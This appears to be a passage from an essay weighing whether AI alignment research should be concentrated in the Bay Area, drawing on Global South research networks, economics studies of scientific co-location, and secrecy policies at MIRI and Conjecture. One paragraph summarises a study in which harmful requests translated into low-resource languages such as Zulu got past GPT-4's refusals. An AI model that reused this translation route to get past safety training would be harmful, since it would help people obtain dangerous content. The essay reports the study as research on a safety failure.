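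More than 1,000 people applied, including some from Oxford and Stanford, and the programme accepted about 1% of them. The fellows came from eight countries, including South Africa, Sudan, India and Brazil, but also Switzerland and the United States. A programme in Africa that pays for flights from anywhere will attract plenty of people who could have gone to Berkeley, and a lecturer in Lusaka has to compete with them. Still, Cape Town is gaining a small community. PIBBSS, which brings people from fields such as neuroscience and philosophy into AI safety, chose the city for a three-month fellowship that began in November (PIBBSS, 2026).

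### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

Fifteen organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. The summit programme called it the Global South AI Safety Research Network. Its founding partners include Digital Futures Lab in India, an AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, ITS Rio in Brazil, and the Global Center on AI Governance, which works mainly on Africa.

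Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South* (2026) records the network's plans for its first year:

- tests of how well AI models work in different languages
- a classification of the harms AI does to women and girls
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
- better methods of evaluation, beginning with effects on jobs
- a study of whether AI tools help doctors and other health workers

Hardly any of this is alignment research in the narrow sense. Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, argued that organisations close to where people use AI can notice risks that laboratory tests miss. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a pregnant woman whose words for her waters breaking translate literally as "thrown away water". An AI system that takes them literally could miss an emergency.

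Chenai Chair, director of the Masakhane African Languages Hub, raised the possibility that an AI farming adviser with a male voice could increase violence against women in places where men and women are very unequal. An engineer in San Francisco would be unlikely to think of this risk.

The members get more support from governments and companies than from funders of alignment research. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes a related project, the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which the Center leads with the University of Cape Town. Canada's development research agency and the British foreign ministry fund the Hub. Microsoft's head of responsible AI spoke at the network's launch.

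The network reaches researchers elsewhere mainly through conferences and reports. The network announced a Global South AI Safety Report in Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026) and hopes to publish the report before the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland. Aneja also went to Singapore for a new scientific meeting on AI safety. Balaraman Ravindran, who runs the centre in Madras, was already worried in February that too many such networks were starting at once, and asked them to coordinate.

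### Obstacles that hold each other in place

All these programmes remove some of the obstacles to joining the field. A former editor in Russian-language media argued on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 that removing some may not be enough. The writer had come to AI safety after fifteen years in another career and had moved to the United States. The writer thought most ways into the field suit someone young, academic and fluent in English who can relocate and work unpaid for a while. Mid-career people from other countries tend to face several obstacles at once, with less money and time to spare, qualifications that employers may discount, and nobody to introduce them.

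The writer called these barriers interlocking. A journalist in Almaty, for example, might support two children, have no contacts in AI safety and find it tiring to argue in English. A grant for a conference ticket wouldn't give the journalist a week off work, and time off wouldn't help much without somebody to meet. Each form of help is useful only with the others, so the organisers of a programme that offers just one may conclude that people like this aren't interested.

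Such programmes still have some use, since a travel grant helps an applicant who lacks only the fare. But that applicant was already close to getting in, and a funder who counts successful grantees will see many like them and miss the people for whom the grant made no difference.

The writer thought some barriers were much easier than others to overcome alone. Someone with an unfamiliar degree can publish a small, well-made test of an AI model, as the writer did, and readers can judge the work for themselves. Nobody can build a network by effort alone, because it depends on other people choosing to answer. People who watch a conference online can see the talks, which are usually the easiest part to get, but they miss the corridor conversations where people hear about projects.

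The post also argued that many people in AI safety show care by stating their uncertainty and setting out each assumption. They may think that a scholar reasons badly if that scholar comes from a tradition where authority rests on drawing together a large body of material. The post recommended short, paid, part-time tasks, which would give newcomers an income and let organisers judge their work before committing more money. It also called for free online groups designed for remote members from the start.

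All this rests on one person's experience, as the writer acknowledged, and the writer was living in the United States by then. But the argument about networks fits what happened to the two East African groups. ILINA, whose coordinator had studied at Harvard and Cambridge, won hundreds of thousands of dollars, while the volunteers of AI Safety East Africa lacked money for basic running costs. The groups may differ in other ways, and two cases can't show which difference mattered.

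ILINA's fellowship is part-time, paid and remote, and it comes with a mentor, which removes several barriers at once. But it is meant for people early in their careers, so a senior lecturer might feel out of place.

### What scientists lose when they cannot move

Economists have studied how much a scientist's work suffers when they have to live in a country less favorable to research. This is hard to measure because scientists who settle in the United States may be more able or ambitious than those who don't, so they might have published more wherever they lived.

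*How Important Is U.S. Location for Research in Science?* (2016), by Shulamit Kahn and Megan MacGarvie, estimates how living outside the United States affects what scientists publish. Foreign students with Fulbright scholarships come to America on J-1 visas and fall under the two-year home-residence rule, while other foreign students can look for work in the United States straight away. Kahn and MacGarvie compared the later publications of nearly 500 scientists, matching Fulbright scholars with similar foreign students who had taken doctorates in the same fields at American universities. Some Fulbright scholars obtained waivers or came back later, so the study based its estimate on the scholarship's rule, which pushed people abroad regardless of ability.

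Scientists from poor countries did substantially less research when they were outside the United States, and other scientists cited it less. Being outside the United States made little difference for scientists from rich countries.

If alignment research works the same way, the professor in Zurich loses little by staying in Switzerland, while the postdoc in Nairobi may lose a lot. The result for rich countries also suggests that the United States has no special advantage over other places with good universities and enough money. But the study compares countries, not cities, and its scientists trained before video calls were routine. Alignment researchers are also much more concentrated in one region than chemists or biologists are, so a professor in Zurich could lose more by being far from Berkeley than a Swiss chemist loses by being far from Boston.

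Like some alignment research, mathematics needs little equipment. *Invisible Geniuses* (Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé, 2020) followed people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad as teenagers between 1981 and 2000. All contestants get the same problems, so their scores roughly measure early ability, regardless of where they later studied. Contestants from low-income countries went on to publish 34 per cent fewer mathematics papers than those from high-income countries with the same scores, and received 56 per cent fewer citations.

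These gaps are only partly an effect of staying at home. Contestants from poor countries were less likely to become research mathematicians at all, and some probably chose careers that would support their families. But a field looking for mathematical talent loses people whether they can't get a visa or become software engineers at a bank in Hanoi.

In a later study, *Why U.S. Immigration Matters for the Global Advancement of Science*, Agarwal, Gaulé, Ina Ganguli and Geoff Smith found that Olympiad medallists who moved to the United States were up to six times as productive as others with similar teenage scores. That figure almost certainly exaggerates the effect of moving, because American universities choose whom to admit and the most determined medallists apply. More useful here is the survey evidence that cost was a major reason why medallists from developing countries did not study abroad.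 The researchers estimated that paying for them to go could raise the scientific output of future groups by 42 per cent.

This research supports the lost-talent claim in general, though nobody has repeated it for alignment researchers. It doesn't obviously support spreading the field out, because if scientists from poor countries do better in America, a funder could reasonably conclude that the best remedy is to bring more of them to Berkeley where the law allows.

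### Missing people and missing knowledge

People who want the field to include more researchers from the Global South make two arguments, often in the same speech. One is that the field is losing talented people, and this applies to a gifted mathematician from Malawi whether or not that person knows anything special about Malawi. The other is that researchers in the hubs don't speak most of the world's languages and can't see many of the harms AI does, so they need colleagues who can.

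The second argument clearly holds for testing AI products for use in hospitals and on farms. Abhishek Singh of India's AI mission pointed out at the network's launch that developers evaluate most models largely in English, while India alone has 22 official languages. It is less clear how much local knowledge matters to technical alignment.

Location probably matters very little for much of that work. Detecting whether a model is hiding its aims from its testers, or working out how its internal computations produce an answer, is the same problem in Nairobi as in Oakland. The Cape Town projects on private information and cooperation would have made as much sense in either city.

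Language is an exception. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and gave them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It refused nearly all of the requests in English, but 79 per cent got through when an attacker could try several of these languages in turn. This is a technical alignment failure, because the model had learned to refuse in some languages without learning to refuse in general, though later models may well do better. But the three researchers worked at Brown University in Rhode Island and used Google Translate, so they didn't need a Zulu speaker to find the problem.

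Evaluators might need someone who speaks the local language to find less obvious failures. An automatic translation into English could make a bad answer about "thrown away water" look harmless, and an evaluator who relied on it would miss the problem. The same applies to training a model on human judgements of which answers are good. Advice about childbirth in rural Malawi should be judged by someone who knows how people there talk about it.

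Local experts can't check everything either. Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages, and Chair's organisation works on 50. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft asked how anyone could extend careful, community-led evaluation to thousands of languages and sustain it. Technical researchers could help by finding ways to make safety training carry over between languages, and they would need speakers of many languages to check whether it worked.

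Seeking out researchers for their local knowledge can also limit the work they are offered. If organisers in Berkeley want Kenyan researchers for their knowledge of Kenya, a Kenyan who would rather study deception in language models may get many invitations to panels on African languages and none to join a research team. Grace Chege of ILINA took part in *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), a webinar run by the Brookings Institution. Such events are worthwhile, but they don't replace research jobs on topics unrelated to a researcher's region.

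Relocating researchers also works less well when the field lacks local knowledge. A mathematician who moves to California keeps their talent, but someone who knows how nurses in Lilongwe use a chatbot would gradually lose that knowledge there.

### A visit from Beijing

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, shows how useful it can be to visit the Bay Area without moving there. Maxwell (2026), drawing on a Politico article, reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* that Concordia staff briefed technical staff and others at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026 on how China approaches AI safety. They also attended an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley and met technology companies in New York and Washington.

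According to Kwan Yee Ng, who leads Concordia's international work, the Americans particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down advanced AI if the United States did the same, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. The Americans couldn't easily answer these questions among themselves. Concordia could help answer them because it works in Beijing, and its staff would have had less to tell OpenAI if they had moved to Berkeley five years earlier.

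Few researchers could arrange such a trip. Concordia was already known abroad for its reports on AI safety in China, and had briefed more than a dozen organisations, including Google DeepMind, on one of them. It also offered information about a rival power. A lecturer in Recife with a new idea about interpretability has nothing as obviously scarce to offer, and may not get a reply to an email.

The subject also suited a short visit, because a well-informed guest can explain Chinese policy in an afternoon. But two groups running experiments on the same problem need to exchange failed results and half-formed ideas for months, which they can't do with one trip a year.

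## Experiments on whether working side by side speeds research

Defenders of the Bay Area hub think that two groups working on the same problem exchange failed results much better over lunch than by video call. Economists have tested versions of this belief in other sciences. The main difficulty is that scientists choose their neighbours. Two people on the same corridor may write good papers because they talk every day, or they may have asked for offices there because they already wanted to work together. The most informative studies therefore use experiments, or events that moved scientists for reasons unrelated to their research.

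### Laboratories that moved because of asbestos

After a 1996 report on asbestos and cancer, the French government banned the material from public buildings. The Jussieu campus in Paris, home to one of the country's leading science universities, contained a lot of it. To clear the campus, a separate public body moved laboratories in five waves over 17 years, starting in 1997 and often at short notice. The scientists had little say in where they went, and many ended up next to people they had never worked with.

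*Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) used 39,527 publications from 1980 to 2010 to compare pairs of laboratories before and after these moves. The moves put 383 pairs into the same building and separated 248. Once two laboratories shared a building, they were 3.5 times more likely to publish together in a given year. Joint papers were rare, with only about one pair in 250 publishing together in any year.

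Sharing a building might help scientists find collaborators, or it might make joint work easier once they have found them. To separate these explanations, Catalini studied neighbouring laboratories that had to move apart. If being close makes joint work easier, their collaboration should have fallen after the move, but on average it did not fall significantly. The gain from moving together also came mainly from laboratories that worked on different topics and cited different literature, and so had probably not met at conferences. Laboratories with similar topics showed no clear gain from becoming neighbours, though they may have collaborated a little less after separating.

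Closeness did affect the quality of joint work. Among pairs that collaborated, those sharing a building were 1.36 times more likely to produce a paper in the top quarter by citations, and pairs that separated produced fewer such papers. After two laboratories had shared a building for five years or more, the literature they cited was 20 per cent more similar, even excluding their joint papers.

This is fairly encouraging for a professor in Zurich, who could meet people in Berkeley and then work with them from home, although the best results would suffer somewhat. But the extra joint papers in Paris appeared only two years or more after the laboratories became neighbours. Writing and publishing a paper accounts for some of that delay, but a three-month visit may still be too short.

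The moves were not random, and Catalini could observe only collaborations that led to a publication. However, joint work did not rise before the moves, which suggests that laboratories were not arranging to sit beside partners they had already chosen. A more serious limit is that new neighbours partly replaced other partners. During the moves, laboratories did a smaller share of their work with other laboratories on the campus, because they lost more joint work with distant ones than they gained with near ones. The figure of 3.5 is therefore weak evidence of how much extra science the campus produced.

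Laboratories at Jussieu were on average 170 metres apart, and never more than about 450. Many organisations in Berkeley are farther apart than that. The study is therefore better evidence for sharing an office, such as Constellation, than for concentrating a whole field in one region. A shared office in Zurich might do just as well if the right people worked in it.

### Distant teams and new ideas

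Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) studied distance between cities instead of buildings. In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, published in *Nature* in 2023, they examined whether teams spread over several cities made fewer breakthroughs than teams in one city, using about 20 million papers published since 1960 and 4 million patents filed since 1976.

They measured breakthroughs with a disruption score, which depends on how later papers cite a work:

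D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite its references but not the work. A score near 1 means the work has largely replaced what came before it, and a score below zero means it mostly extended earlier research. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.96, while the 2001 paper on the human genome scores slightly below zero.

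Among papers by authors in the same place, 28 per cent scored above zero, compared with 22 per cent when the authors were more than 600 kilometres apart. For patents the figures were 67 and 55 per cent. Much of this gap had other causes, such as differences in field, period and team size. When Lin and colleagues adjusted for these and for differences between individual authors, the figures for papers were 20.4 and 19.5 per cent. The remaining difference is small, though real in a sample this large. Distant teams' papers also received more citations on average, so which arrangement is better depends on what one wants from research.

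Some journals ask authors to state what each contributed, and Lin and colleagues collected these statements for 89,575 papers. The same scientists helped conceive the research 63 per cent of the time when their team was in one city, but 51 per cent when it was spread across more than one. Their share of the experimental work hardly changed.

Distance mattered most when one author was much better known than the other. In local teams, two authors were just as likely to have conceived the research together when their citation counts differed as when they were similar. In distant teams, the chance fell from 33 per cent for pairs with similar counts to 23 per cent for the most unequal pairs. A lecturer in Recife who works remotely with a famous researcher in Berkeley may therefore spend more time running experiments than choosing them. The drop may be partly because famous researchers look for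 distant partners when they need a particular technique.

*Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022), another study by Carl Benedikt Frey, suggests that distance is less harmful today. It followed teams whose members began at one institution and later worked at different ones, and counted research as disruptive if it scored in the top tenth for disruption. On average over sixty years, a team's chance of producing such research fell by 0.6 percentage points after it split, from about 10 per cent. But this drop occurred only before 2010. Splitting had no clear effect over the 2010s as a whole, and after 2015 the split teams did better.

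Chen and colleagues attribute the change to tools such as Zoom, Slack and shared documents, most of which became common after 2010. As evidence, they found a smaller penalty for teams in countries with more broadband connections. This was a working paper, and the newest papers it studied had had little time to collect citations, though comparing papers within the same field and year reduces that problem.

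The two studies seem to conflict, because Lin and colleagues report that distant teams were less disruptive in every period. But the studies define distant teams differently. A team from Harvard and MIT, both in Cambridge, Massachusetts, counts as local in one study and distributed in the other. The teams that Chen and colleagues followed had also worked at the same institution before they split. Like the researchers in the separated Paris laboratories, their members already knew each other, so the teams' success after 2015 does not show that strangers would do as well over Zoom.

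Nobody assigned these scientists to near or distant teams, but Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav randomly assigned people to work face to face or on a video call in an experiment that *Nature* published in 2022. According to Nature Asia, they recruited 1,490 people at a telecommunications company's sites in five countries and put them in pairs. Each pair thought of new products and chose one to submit. The pairs in the same room had more ideas, and more creative ones. The video pairs were just as good at choosing between ideas, and Scientific American reports that the submitted ideas were of similar quality.

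Brucks and Levav discarded their results from Poland, where the company's engineers met in a hotel conference room. Medical Xpress (2022) quotes their complaint that many participants ignored the instructions and showed "a notable preoccupation with the hotel catering's coffee and cookie station". Brucks recommends turning the camera off while thinking of ideas, so that people can walk about and look around.

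A short session on product ideas also differs greatly from a research project, in which people return to a bad idea for weeks before they see what is wrong with it. Horvát and Uzzi (2022), in their commentary *Virtual collaboration hinders idea generation*, treated the experiment as a first step towards learning which ways of communicating suit creative work.

### When colleagues disappear

If scientists benefit from having good colleagues nearby, their work should suffer when those colleagues leave. In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from public service, which included most university professors. By the end of 1934 it had dismissed 13.6 per cent of Germany's physicists, 13.1 per cent of its chemists and 18.3 per cent of its mathematicians. The losses included Albert Einstein and John von Neumann. Some departments lost several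 of their best people, while others lost nobody.

*Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) uses records of scientists at German universities from 1925 to 1938 to measure how the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists affected the productivity of the colleagues who remained. Scientists in the departments that lost the most colleagues did not become less productive than those in departments that lost no one. Even the loss of very distinguished colleagues had no measurable effect.

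In an earlier draft of the paper, Waldinger (2009) estimated that losing a co-author of average quality made a scientist about 13 per cent less productive in physics and 16.5 per cent less productive in chemistry. Only scientists who had written with the lost co-author in the four years before the dismissal became less productive. Many of these co-authors had worked at different universities from the scientists who stayed.

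Evidence from 1930s Germany may not apply well to Berkeley, because a dictatorship can damage research in many ways, although Waldinger found no sign that changes in funding or incentives explained the results. The period is still useful to study because scientists had no email or video calls and kept in touch through letters and conferences. If professors did not depend on nearby colleagues even then, it is hard to argue that they must do so now.

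In another version of *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger reports that the quality of a department's professors mattered a great deal to its doctoral students, though not to the other professors. Students have few contacts outside their own university, so they rely on the people around them. The same is probably true of someone on a first alignment fellowship, but much less so of an academic who has been writing to colleagues abroad for twenty years.

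Modern evidence on co-authors points the same way. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. They compared 5,267 of these scientists' co-authors with similar people whose eminent co-authors had not died. After a death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover.

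Co-authors at the dead scientist's own institution lost no more than those elsewhere, but co-authors who worked on the most similar topics lost considerably more than the rest. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that scientists belong to an "invisible college" of people with the same interests, wherever they work.

The comparison by location is weaker than it looks. Azoulay and colleagues note that a university may help those affected by a death, for example by hiring somebody new, which could hide a larger loss. Nearby colleagues may also have lost an ally in arguments over laboratory space, a loss unrelated to ideas. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest difference in either direction. And because everyone studied had already written with the eminent scientist, the study cannot show how the death affected nearby colleagues who had only talked with the scientist.

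Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, also used the deaths of eminent life scientists. They measured how intellectually close each pair of collaborators was from their publications and citations. After a scientist died, high-quality output fell significantly only among collaborators who had been intellectually close to them. This supports the older finding about subjects, but the study does not test the effect of geographic distance.

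On this evidence, a professor in Zurich with two good co-authors in Berkeley already has most of what an established scientist gains from other scientists, but a professor without such co-authors has to find them first.

### Ninety minutes in the same room

In early 2012, Harvard Medical School offered $800,000 in grants for new uses of medical imaging. Applicants had to attend one of three evening events and apply with at least one partner. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* describes how Boudreau, Brady and colleagues used these events to test the effects of a short meeting. They randomly assigned the 402 attendees to separate rooms, where for 90 minutes people took turns standing beside a poster of their own idea and walking round to see everyone else's.

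Two people who had been in the same room had a 0.28 per cent chance of applying for a grant together, 75 per cent higher than the 0.16 per cent chance for two people who had been in different rooms. The effect of working in the same hospital was only about three times as large. The absolute gain was small. Twelve rooms of about 33 people contain some 6,500 pairs, so the three evenings probably created about eight extra partnerships. The result is also statistically fragile, since it passes the usual 5 per cent test in only some versions of the analysis.

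After the events, everybody received a booklet with the names, contact details and posters of all the participants, and Harvard already had a searchable website of its researchers. People in different rooms could read about each other's ideas, but they were still less likely to team up than people who had met. This matters for alignment research because the field puts so much online.

All the participants worked at Harvard or its hospitals, mostly a few miles apart, and could easily meet again, so the experiment doesn't show that one evening would be enough for a pair in Zurich and Berkeley. A joint application also doesn't guarantee any research.

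In *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020) followed the same scientists' publications for six years. Electronic badges had recorded who talked to whom. Pairs who talked and had some interests in common went on to write 1.2 more papers together. Pairs from the same field wrote fewer papers together and cited each other less, perhaps because they saw each other as rivals. An organiser who wants new collaborations should therefore invite people whose interests only partly overlap. For alignment, that could mean an economist who studies incentives and an engineer who trains language models, rather than two interpretability researchers.

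Cheaper travel appears to help in the same way. Marginal Revolution's *Lower travel costs boost scientific collaboration* (2018) quotes the abstract of a study by Christian Catalini, Christian Fons-Rosen and Patrick Gaulé, who looked mainly at chemists and checked their findings on mathematicians. When travel became cheaper, scientists took on more novel or high-quality projects. The benefit was greatest for very good scientists in weaker local environments, who could include some of the academics who cannot move to Berkeley.

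Short meetings can probably provide much of a hub's benefit for finding collaborators. They are less likely to replace the daily contact that helps make a joint project excellent, since the separated laboratories in Paris kept collaborating but produced fewer highly cited papers. A sensible arrangement for an established academic might be a week together once or twice a year, with regular calls in between. The four-day workshop that Ben Pace wanted would be a reasonable start.

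### What carries over to alignment

None of these studies covers alignment research specifically. The field's own evidence is mostly impressions, such as MIRI staff's feeling that living together had sped up their work, and employment figures from fellowships that select their participants.

Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis using only fields such as computer science, mathematics and engineering, and found that the average penalty for working in different places was at least as large as in science generally. That average covers sixty years, during most of which nobody could share code over the internet. If the penalty has since disappeared, alignment was probably one of the first fields where it did, because alignment researchers share code and comment on each other's drafts online.

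The benefit of working side by side probably also depends on the stage of the research. Once a team has agreed on an experiment, its members can train the model in Montreal and analyse the results in Nairobi. Research on distant teams and the experiment with video calls suggest that deciding which experiment to run is harder at a distance. Alignment researchers still have many such decisions to make, because they disagree about which problems matter and what would count as solving them. This is the best reason to think that alignment benefits from co-location more than an older science would.

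The same disagreement is a reason for caution. In Paris, neighbours gradually came to cite the same literature, and laboratories that separated took up different topics. If nobody knows which approach to alignment will work, a field whose researchers converge too early could miss the right one. A few groups working elsewhere would be useful partly because they have less everyday contact with other researchers in the field.

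The Paris laboratories gained most from new neighbours whose work was unfamiliar to them, which also suggests that the Bay Area hub brings together the wrong people. Two alignment groups in Berkeley that read the same forum and go to the same parties would have found each other anyway. An economist from Yale or a mathematician from Nairobi would be a more valuable neighbour, but is less likely to be there.

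Defenders of the hub care especially about speed, but the studies provide very little evidence on it. Most counted joint papers, citations or publications per scientist. None measured how long researchers took to answer a question or drop a bad idea. Publication counts also miss much of what alignment researchers do, including work they never write up, so they would not show whether co-location had saved a group six months on a failed approach. The one clear result on timing is the delay in Paris before new neighbours produced anything together, which is a problem for anyone who thinks the field has only a few years left.

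Alignment organisations could test this at little cost. A shared office such as Constellation could assign desks at random, then check a year or two later who had worked together. MATS could randomly assign willing applicants to Berkeley or London and compare their work. The MATS comparison would measure how much benefit Berkeley adds over working in person elsewhere, which is the harder part of the case for a single hub to establish.

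### A break-even calculation

Even if co-location makes researchers more productive, a single hub may produce less research in total if it leaves out too many people. A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how the two effects trade off.

Let each researcher produce 1 unit of work when the field is dispersed. In the hub, each produces 1 + g. A share e of researchers cannot move, and each of them produces r once the others have gone. The value of r is below 1 if they lose colleagues, early drafts or funding as a result. Average output with a hub is then

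(1 − e)(1 + g) + er

and this is greater than 1, the output of the dispersed field, when

e < g / (1 + g − r).

Suppose a field of 100 people produces 100 units of research when dispersed, and a hub raises the output of those who move there by a fifth (g = 0.2). If 20 people cannot move and stop contributing, the other 80 produce 96 units, less than the dispersed field would. If the 20 continue at half their former rate, they add 10 units, bringing the total to 106. The table gives the largest share of people the field can leave out before the hub becomes a net loss.

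| Gain from the hub | Those left out produce nothing (r = 0) | They produce half as much (r = 0.5) | They produce 80 per cent as much (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent (g = 0.05) | 5 per cent | 9 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 20 per cent (g = 0.2) | 17 per cent | 29 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 50 per cent (g = 0.5) | 33 per cent | 50 per cent | 71 per cent |

With a gain of 20 per cent, raising r from 0.5 to 0.8 lets the hub leave out half the field and still break even. People who believe in the hub therefore have a selfish reason to publish their drafts, pay for visits and fund academics elsewhere, because each of these raises r and makes concentration easier to justify.

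The calculation leaves out several things that would change the answer. It treats research as something that adds up, although one proof may be worth more than a hundred ordinary papers. It assumes that everyone who can move does so, and that rent and moving cost nothing. It also keeps the number of researchers fixed, but if Vaniver was right that local communities recruit new people, a dispersed field would grow faster, and the hub would need a larger gain to compensate. It compares one hub with no hub at all, rather than with several smaller ones.

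It also assumes that everyone is equally good. Suppose instead that people who cannot move would produce t times as much as the others in a dispersed field. The hub then wins if

e < g / (g + t(1 − r)).

With g = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the threshold is 29 per cent if the two groups are equally productive. It falls to 17 per cent if those left out are twice as productive and rises to 44 per cent if they are half as productive. Vaniver's impression that most good people could already get to the United States is in effect a guess that t is low.

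In research, a few people often do much of the important work, so a hub's output depends partly on who happens to be unable to move. Suppose that 10 of the 100 researchers produce half of the field's output, and that 20 people again cannot move. If two of the top ten are among those 20, the hub produces 106 units, as before. If none are, it produces about 112. If four are, it produces slightly less than 100, and the field would be better off dispersed. Because 20 people are excluded in every case, a funder would have to find out who they are to know whether the hub is worth it.

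Nobody has measured g or r for alignment. The German evidence suggests that g is close to zero for professors and much higher for students. The research on scientists who had to leave the United States suggests that r is high in rich countries and low in poor ones. If g were 0.05 for professors and 0.3 for beginners, with r at 0.5 for both, a hub could lose 9 per cent of the professors but 37 per cent of the beginners without a net loss. Yet professors find it hardest to move. A hub made up mostly of beginners would not solve the problem, because the German students benefited from having good professors nearby.

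## Secret research at MIRI and the AI companies, and whether nearness protects it

Defenders of the hub also argue that it keeps dangerous findings among people who trust each other. If so, a group in Berkeley has a good reason to leave the professor in Zurich out of a discussion even when the professor's comments would help.

### Why researchers withhold results

Many alignment researchers fear helping somebody build more powerful AI before anyone knows how to control it. Conjecture, an alignment company based in London, wrote an internal policy on findings that might do this and posted it online so that other groups could criticise or copy it. Its examples include code that trains neural networks faster and a theory that could lead to such code. Staff must not even let outsiders know that Conjecture is interested in a published technique for faster training, since that would draw attention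 to the technique. The policy does not cover findings that would merely embarrass the company.

AI companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Transformer reports that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began tightening control over what staff could publish around 2022, when they started turning their research into products. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers for anything unflattering. Researchers sometimes avoided a project because they doubted they could get permission to publish it.

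Companies also worry that a paper could help criminals misuse a model or break into a system. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes OpenAI's prediction in its charter that "safety and security concerns" would reduce its publishing.

A professor who moves to Berkeley might earn enough trust to hear about a dangerous idea, but a company has to keep its commercial secrets even from outsiders who live nearby, especially those with friends at a competitor.

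### MIRI's private research

In November 2018 MIRI announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* that most results would stay inside MIRI unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit.

Soares used two examples to explain the danger. Interval arithmetic gives each number an upper and a lower limit, so the user knows how large the rounding error can be. It makes results more trustworthy without making computers faster, so an alignment idea like this would be safe to publish. An idea like probability theory would be riskier, because the theory was central to how people discovered machine learning, even though a programmer can build software that recognises cats in photographs without thinking much about probability. MIRI was looking for basic concepts that would make AI easier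 to align, and Soares thought nobody could tell in advance which example they would resemble.

He conceded that this worry matters less if powerful AI is very close, because MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence how companies build it. But the argument from speed is most persuasive in that same case, so it is hard to rely on both. A trick for training networks faster would be dangerous however much time is left.

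Soares also thought secrecy helped people think. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves shying away from ideas that might be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats and in set-aside rooms where everyone agreed that nothing would be shared. Under the new policy, they could have an idea first and judge its safety later, and they could save the time it takes to explain half-formed thoughts to strangers.

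None of this requires a hub. Soares remarked that early scientific work had often come from solitary or geographically isolated people, perhaps because they did not have to keep translating their ideas into everybody else's language. A forest would suit a small group doing that kind of work at least as well as an office in Berkeley.

He acknowledged that MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers and raise money, and would get less useful feedback from "visitors, remote scholars, and researchers elsewhere in the world". He invited outsiders working on the same problems to get in touch or consider joining the staff, though for most of them joining would have meant moving to Berkeley.

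### What became of the policy

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's experiment was useful if only because other groups could learn from the consequences. When Soares gave up on the main secret programme in 2020, he did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Outsiders could not help him find out, because they had not seen the work.

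Most of MIRI's other research that year was also private by default. Its published work included Cartesian frames, a new mathematical way of describing an agent and its surroundings, but MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research.

Thomas Kwa joined a later MIRI team, which Soares loosely mentored, in September 2022. Kwa (2023) writes in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* that Soares withheld most of his detailed ideas even from the team, because they were too close to insights about making AI more powerful. Team members needed his approval to repeat what he did tell them. They could share their own ideas, but since the project was meant to teach them to think like him, they could hardly tell which ideas were theirs. Sorting this out took such long conversations that they shared very little.

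Kwa was disappointed with the results and thought the team had been too cautious. When its members eventually talked to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, another non-profit, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier if he had known about them. Both groups were in Berkeley, so distance did not cause the delay. A colleague who joined in May 2023 remembered the project much more warmly and had learned a great deal from it.

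In 2024 MIRI parted ways with its Agent Foundations team, which had worked on the mathematical theory of agents. This and MIRI's turn to communications and policy left it with much less research to keep secret. An organisation that wants to persuade governments also has to explain itself in public.

### Talk leaves fewer written copies

Nearness could protect secrets because people who share an office can talk instead of writing. Anyone can forward a document to a hundred people, but a conversation spreads only if a listener remembers it and chooses to repeat it. Conjecture tells staff to share secrets aloud rather than in writing where possible.

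An unrecorded, encrypted call between Berkeley and Zurich need not leave any more writing than a conversation over lunch. Remote teams do tend to write more, because they can't settle a small question by asking someone at the next desk. But much of the sensitive material in AI research is code, data and trained models, which have to be on a computer wherever the researchers work.

Talking also makes it harder to know who has heard what, so Conjecture keeps a written list for each secret project of who knows about it and what they may tell others, though it accepts that the list is a minor security risk. A group that shares its secrets over lunch has no such list, and may not notice when a visitor at the next table overhears them.

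A vague idea that nobody has written down is probably a little safer to discuss in person than remotely, but inviting a distant professor to a call would give them most of that advantage.

### Acquaintance builds trust

People usually trust someone they have worked beside for five years more than someone they know only by email, and they are often right to. Vaniver, who was doing private research outside MIRI in late 2020, said the concentration of people in the Bay Area made this research possible. It is unclear from the remark whether this was because the people there could keep secrets or because they were good collaborators.

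Conjecture explains in its policy why larger groups are harder to trust with a secret. If each of *n* people independently keeps a secret with probability *p*, all of them keep it with probability *pⁿ*. With 30 people, the chance that nobody leaks is 21 per cent if each is 95 per cent reliable, and 74 per cent if each is 99 per cent reliable.

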